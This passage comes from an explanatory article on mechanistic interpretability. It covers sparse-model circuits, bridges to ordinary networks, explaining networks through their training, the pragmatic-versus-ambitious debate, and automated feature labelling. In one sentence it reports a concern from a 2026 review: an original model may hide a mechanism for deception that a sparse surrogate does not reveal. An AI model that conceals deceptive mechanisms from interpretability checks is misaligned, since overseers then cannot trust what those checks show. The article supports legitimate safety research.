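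These predictions were about new inputs, so they are stronger evidence for the account than its small size. The account is still incomplete. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and it leaves out other channels and neurons with another 1,217. The researchers interpreted only three of the 20 tasks by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Gao adds that neurons picked at random from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

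Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without making it larger gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both. Even so, Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to catch up with the most capable models. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and to look for patterns that recur in ordinary networks.

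### Bridges to ordinary networks

To explain an existing network, the same researchers train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge before each attention layer and each layer of neurons converts the existing network's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards mixed runs, which start in one model and cross to the other at a bridge, for matching the existing network's output.

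In one experiment, the prompt contained text that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers set the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to its value for a single mark, converted this change into a matching change for the ordinary model, and added it to that model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used small, four-layer models, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

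The circuits by themselves explain only the sparse networks. Networks that do the same task can use different algorithms, as the Clock and Pizza networks did, and training with so few weights may well favour some algorithms over others. The long lists that cause errors in the sparse network also cause errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is some evidence that the ordinary models also count brackets by averaging, although another method might fail on long lists too.

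The bridges provide more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the ordinary model and observed its answer. But a steering vector, which can be found without a sparse model, might have had the same effect. A harder test would be to use the sparse circuit to predict how the ordinary model behaves when several of its parts are removed, on inputs not used to train the bridges. Until such tests succeed, the sparse model is a surrogate that has performed well on two tasks. Gao concedes in a footnote that building new models makes the comparison with earlier circuits harder, and he guesses that the method can feasibly be extended to existing models.

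In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that this matters for safety because the original may have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the surrogate.

### Explaining the training instead of the weights

In 2019, Konrad Kording, who also co-wrote the microprocessor study, and Timothy Lillicrap concluded that networks trained to recognise objects are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network, but training it produces millions of weights. On this view, a good explanation describes the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to development and learning.

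The proposal does extremely well on compression, at least if we don't count the training data. The code, data and random starting weights together meet Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation, since anyone could in principle rerun the training and get the same network. But that would take an enormous amount of computation and produce the same unreadable weights. The code may explain why all five of Nanda and colleagues' modular addition networks learned to add angles, but not why a particular one uses frequency 14, which someone would need to know to predict what happens when that frequency is removed.

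Explaining networks through their training still has practical advantages. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data. Their models, with 6.9 billion weights, still resisted learning the missing material after 10,000 further training steps. Without examining any weights, the researchers knew something important about what the models could do. Such knowledge complements the learning mechanics of Simon and colleagues. It explains why a network acquired an ability, but not how the network uses it.

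### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, since neither DeepMind's team nor Gao can be sure whether the ambitious programme will succeed. They mainly disagree about how long to wait for results. In the comments on Gao's post, one supporter of ambitious work would call an approach promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of work by AI systems. DeepMind's team wants its exploratory projects to show some results within weeks.

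Barez and colleagues treat the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as two of six orientations in the field, and consider none of them best for every purpose. They recommend pragmatic work to people who need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to people who want a long-term guarantee that a system has no harmful behaviour. The second recommendation is hard to act on, because they also say ambitious work has produced results mainly in small, controlled settings. They write that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, which is far from a guarantee. They think most AI services can reasonably go into use with partial understanding and good safeguards, and they say the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer is largely untested.

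The hope for a complete account and the fear that it would take too long both depend partly on whether people or AI models do the work. Researchers already automate some of it. In a typical pipeline, a language model reads texts that activate a feature and proposes a label. Another model uses only the label to predict the feature's activity on new texts, and the label passes if the predictions match the actual activity. Newer systems also propose explanations of whole circuits, or of single weights, as in the work of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim.

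Nobody seems to have measured how much human work these systems save for an explanation of a given quality. They label features faster than people do, but a model can repeat a systematic mistake across millions of features, so people still have to check the labels. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample of the explanations, for instance 5 per cent. For the 30 million features in the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, that would be 1.5 million explanations. At one minute each, checking them would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work, and would cover only the features' labels, not the connections between features. A much smaller sample could still estimate how often the labels are wrong, but it would probably miss a rare and dangerous mistake.
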